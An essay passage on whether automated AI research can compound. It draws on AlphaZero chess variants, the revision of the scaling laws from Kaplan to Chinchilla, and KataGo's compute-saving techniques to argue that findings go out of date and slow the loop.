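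Weston and Foerster also classify self-improving systems by which parts can learn. In Absolute Zero, the model's parameters and training data change while the objective stays fixed. In systems that grade their own answers, the objective changes too, and it is an open problem whether their judgements are reliable and match what people value. Weston and Foerster conclude that people and AI should identify problems and build benchmarks together, partly because an autonomous system might pursue a version of "solving AI" that ignores human needs. Their paper does not test this position, so it gives no evidence that such collaboration would be faster than an autonomous system.

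Under this objection the loop can still run, but only on goals that somebody has already turned into a score, and the rate at which people produce new goals may limit everything else. If choosing and revising goals takes a tenth of the time on a project and continues at human speed, the project can become at most ten times as fast, even if the rest of the work is instant. This limit affects a laboratory that can settle on one measurable goal for years much less than a field where researchers are still working out what they want to know.

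### Chess with new rules

The other objection is that what a researcher learns goes out of date. Games offer a clean test of this because a designer can change the rules. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik to study nine variants of chess. One banned castling, another let pawns advance two squares from anywhere on the board, a third counted stalemate as a win, and a fourth let players capture their own pieces.

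The researchers trained AlphaZero from scratch on each of the nine variants instead of adapting a program that already played ordinary chess, and the same method worked on all of them. The relative values of the pieces differed between them, so the judgement a network had learned from ordinary chess would have been partly wrong in the variants.

The loop still worked after each change, but it needed another training run. For chess, that run was modest, since AlphaZero had originally learned the game in nine hours, though on thousands of chips. Retraining was limited because everyone knew exactly when the rules had changed and what the new ones were, and the search could use them at once. Even with an untrained network, the search produced legal positions and correct results, so the apprentice had a sound expert to learn from at the start.

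Starting again may not always be necessary. Jang took a network trained on the 9x9 board and trained it further on a mixture of 9x9 and 19x19 games. The resulting network easily beat one trained only on 9x9, even when they played on 9x9. Changing the board size is a smaller change than changing how a pawn moves, but the example shows that learning can carry over when the old and new problems share enough structure.

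### Findings that expire or turn out to be wrong

Researchers are rarely told when the rules change. The scaling laws illustrate how such a change can affect a selector that learns from past experiments, such as Lee and colleagues' ForeCritic.

The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, *N*, multiplied by the number of tokens of text it trains on, *D*. A developer with a larger budget, *C*, has to divide the increase between the two. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best choice was

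*N* ∝ *C*^0.73 and *D* ∝ *C*^0.27,

so most of the increase should go into a larger model. Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models and concluded that both exponents should be about 0.5.

| Increase in computing | Model size, 2020 formula | Training data, 2020 formula | Model size, 2022 formula | Training data, 2022 formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10x | 5.4x | 1.9x | 3.2x | 3.2x |
| 1,000x | 155x | 6.5x | 32x | 32x |

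The two formulas differ modestly at ten times the computing, but at a thousand times, the older one gives a model almost five times as large as the newer one. Hoffmann and colleagues checked their result by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It outperformed Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens with about the same computing.

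A selector trained on experiments from 2020 and 2021 would probably have learned to favour large models trained on relatively little text, because laboratories were building those at the time. It would then have given a run like Chinchilla's a low rank and seldom chosen it, so evidence against its ranking would not have accumulated. Self-play Go programs kept misjudging rings of stones for the same reason.

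Between 2020 and 2022, researchers revised their estimate of the rules of language modelling, but the rules themselves stayed the same. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attribute much of the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. They left out the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. These make up a large share of a small model but a small share of a large one, so leaving them out distorted a trend measured on small models. The error is therefore closer to a bad value function than to a new variant of chess. Correcting it took a large set of experiments covering options that the accepted formula ranked low. An automated laboratory could run such a set too, but it would have to use compute on runs that its own selector ranked low.

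Other findings do go out of date. Jang discusses attempts around 2023 to train language models to reason by rewarding only correct final answers. The intermediate reasoning was gibberish, and many researchers concluded that they would need to supervise every step. The Chinese company DeepSeek later showed with its R1 models that rewarding final answers could work. Jang thinks the most important difference was a stronger starting model, which could already produce some coherent reasoning for training to reinforce. He also credits training on the model's latest attempts, automatic checks of the answers, and enough computing power to generate many long attempts. He concludes that a method that fails from a weak starting point may still work from a strong one.

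Both results were correct when researchers obtained them. A selector trained on the 2023 failures would have steered researchers away from the experiment that succeeded, and more data from 2023 would only have made it more confident. This doesn't quite happen in self-play, because the rules that decide the winner never change. In AI research, each new generation of models can change which methods work, so the loop's own progress helps make its earlier lessons obsolete.

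People have the same trouble. In *Smooth Exponentials for Robotics*, Jang (2026) recalls believing that household robots would need millions of hours of recordings from robots that people controlled remotely in customers' homes. He now thinks most of the training can use other data, such as video filmed from a person's point of view, with only a small amount from the robot itself. Human experts eventually revise such beliefs, and a selector could too if it kept training on recent results, as Bai and colleagues' selector did on four tasks. Short pilot runs also help because they test an idea under current conditions.

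### KataGo's fifty-fold saving

Savings in computation, like beliefs, can become outdated. The best-documented savings in Go are KataGo's. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), by its developer, David Wu, reports that KataGo needed about one fiftieth of the computation of comparable methods. After 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics processors, KataGo surpassed the final version of ELF OpenGo, a strong Facebook program that had used thousands of them for about two weeks.

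Wu estimated how much six of his techniques contributed by removing them one at a time.

| Technique | How it works | Estimated saving |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search | Most moves get a quick search and some a full one, so more games finish | 1.37x |
| Forced exploration | The search tries neglected moves, then drops most of the forced visits from the training target | 1.25x |
| Global pooling | Every part of the network can use information from the whole board | 1.60x |
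| Predicting the reply | The network also learns to predict the opponent's next move | 1.30x |
| Predicting ownership and score | The network also learns who will own each point and by how much the game will be won | 1.65x |
| Go-specific inputs | The network receives facts such as which groups are close to capture | 1.55x |

The six figures multiply to about 9.1x. The remaining factor of five or so must have come from other design choices, or from benefits that grow over longer runs than these tests. The first four techniques, which could help in other games, give a combined factor of 3.6. The last two depend on the rules of Go and give a factor of 2.6, so a researcher applying Wu's methods to a different problem would probably lose a good part of the gain.

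Wu's method of measurement avoids counting the same benefit twice when two techniques do the same job, because removing either one has little effect while the other remains. But each figure gives a technique's value only alongside the other five, on 2019 hardware and at one scale of training.

Jang suspects such savings are temporary. He said in the Dwarkesh Podcast interview that some of KataGo's methods for speeding up learning matter less on current processors, which are far more powerful than the V100-class processors Wu used. He expects separate savings to add up even less well after a few more years of better hardware. Patel had heard rumours of a related problem at AI companies, where good ideas from different people interacted badly and a large training run failed.

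Jang's own project only partly supports the claim that the savings fade. Jang found that varying the amount of search, the first technique in the table, still gave the best results when generating games in April 2026, seven years after Wu's paper. But evaluating positions in batches, ordinary engineering for modern processors, made the program about four times as fast, a larger gain than any single row of the table. AutoGo also began with a network trained on KataGo's data. That starting point may be the most lasting result of Wu's work, because strong play that KataGo produced with little compute helped the next project even where the techniques behind it no longer mattered.

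### How much a changing field slows the loop

Obsolescence can greatly slow compounding or reverse it. Suppose each round of research makes a laboratory 30 per cent more efficient, but new hardware and new models then cancel a fifth of its accumulated efficiency. The net gain is 4 per cent a round (1.3 × 0.8 = 1.04), so efficiency takes about 18 rounds to double instead of fewer than 3. If the changes cancelled a quarter, the laboratory would become 2.5 per cent less efficient each round (1.3 × 0.75 = 0.975).

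The result is different when gains do not grow with the laboratory's existing efficiency. If each round adds 10 points of efficiency and loses a fifth of the previous total, the total levels off at 50 points. Changing rules therefore slow growth when gains would otherwise compound, and can stop it when gains are constant. Which case applies depends on how fast lessons expire relative to the rate of learning, and nobody has measured that for research taste.

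Parts of the work are much less exposed to changing conditions. When an agent makes a program run faster, tunes a network on a fixed dataset or proves a theorem in Lean, the conditions stay the same long enough for it to learn and reuse what it finds. Jang's agents also did best on these kinds of task. The most exposed skill is predicting how methods will behave at the next scale, which is also the skill that would save a frontier laboratory the most computing.

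Progress across a whole field can still look steady. Jang observes that individual projects stall and restart while the capabilities of coding models have risen smoothly, because differences between projects average out when enough people try enough approaches. He also argues that aggregate capability tracks the computing used to produce it. If he is right, capability should rise smoothly even if most individual savings fade and other people replace them with new ones. A smooth rise would therefore not show that researchers, human or automated, were learning more from each experiment than before.
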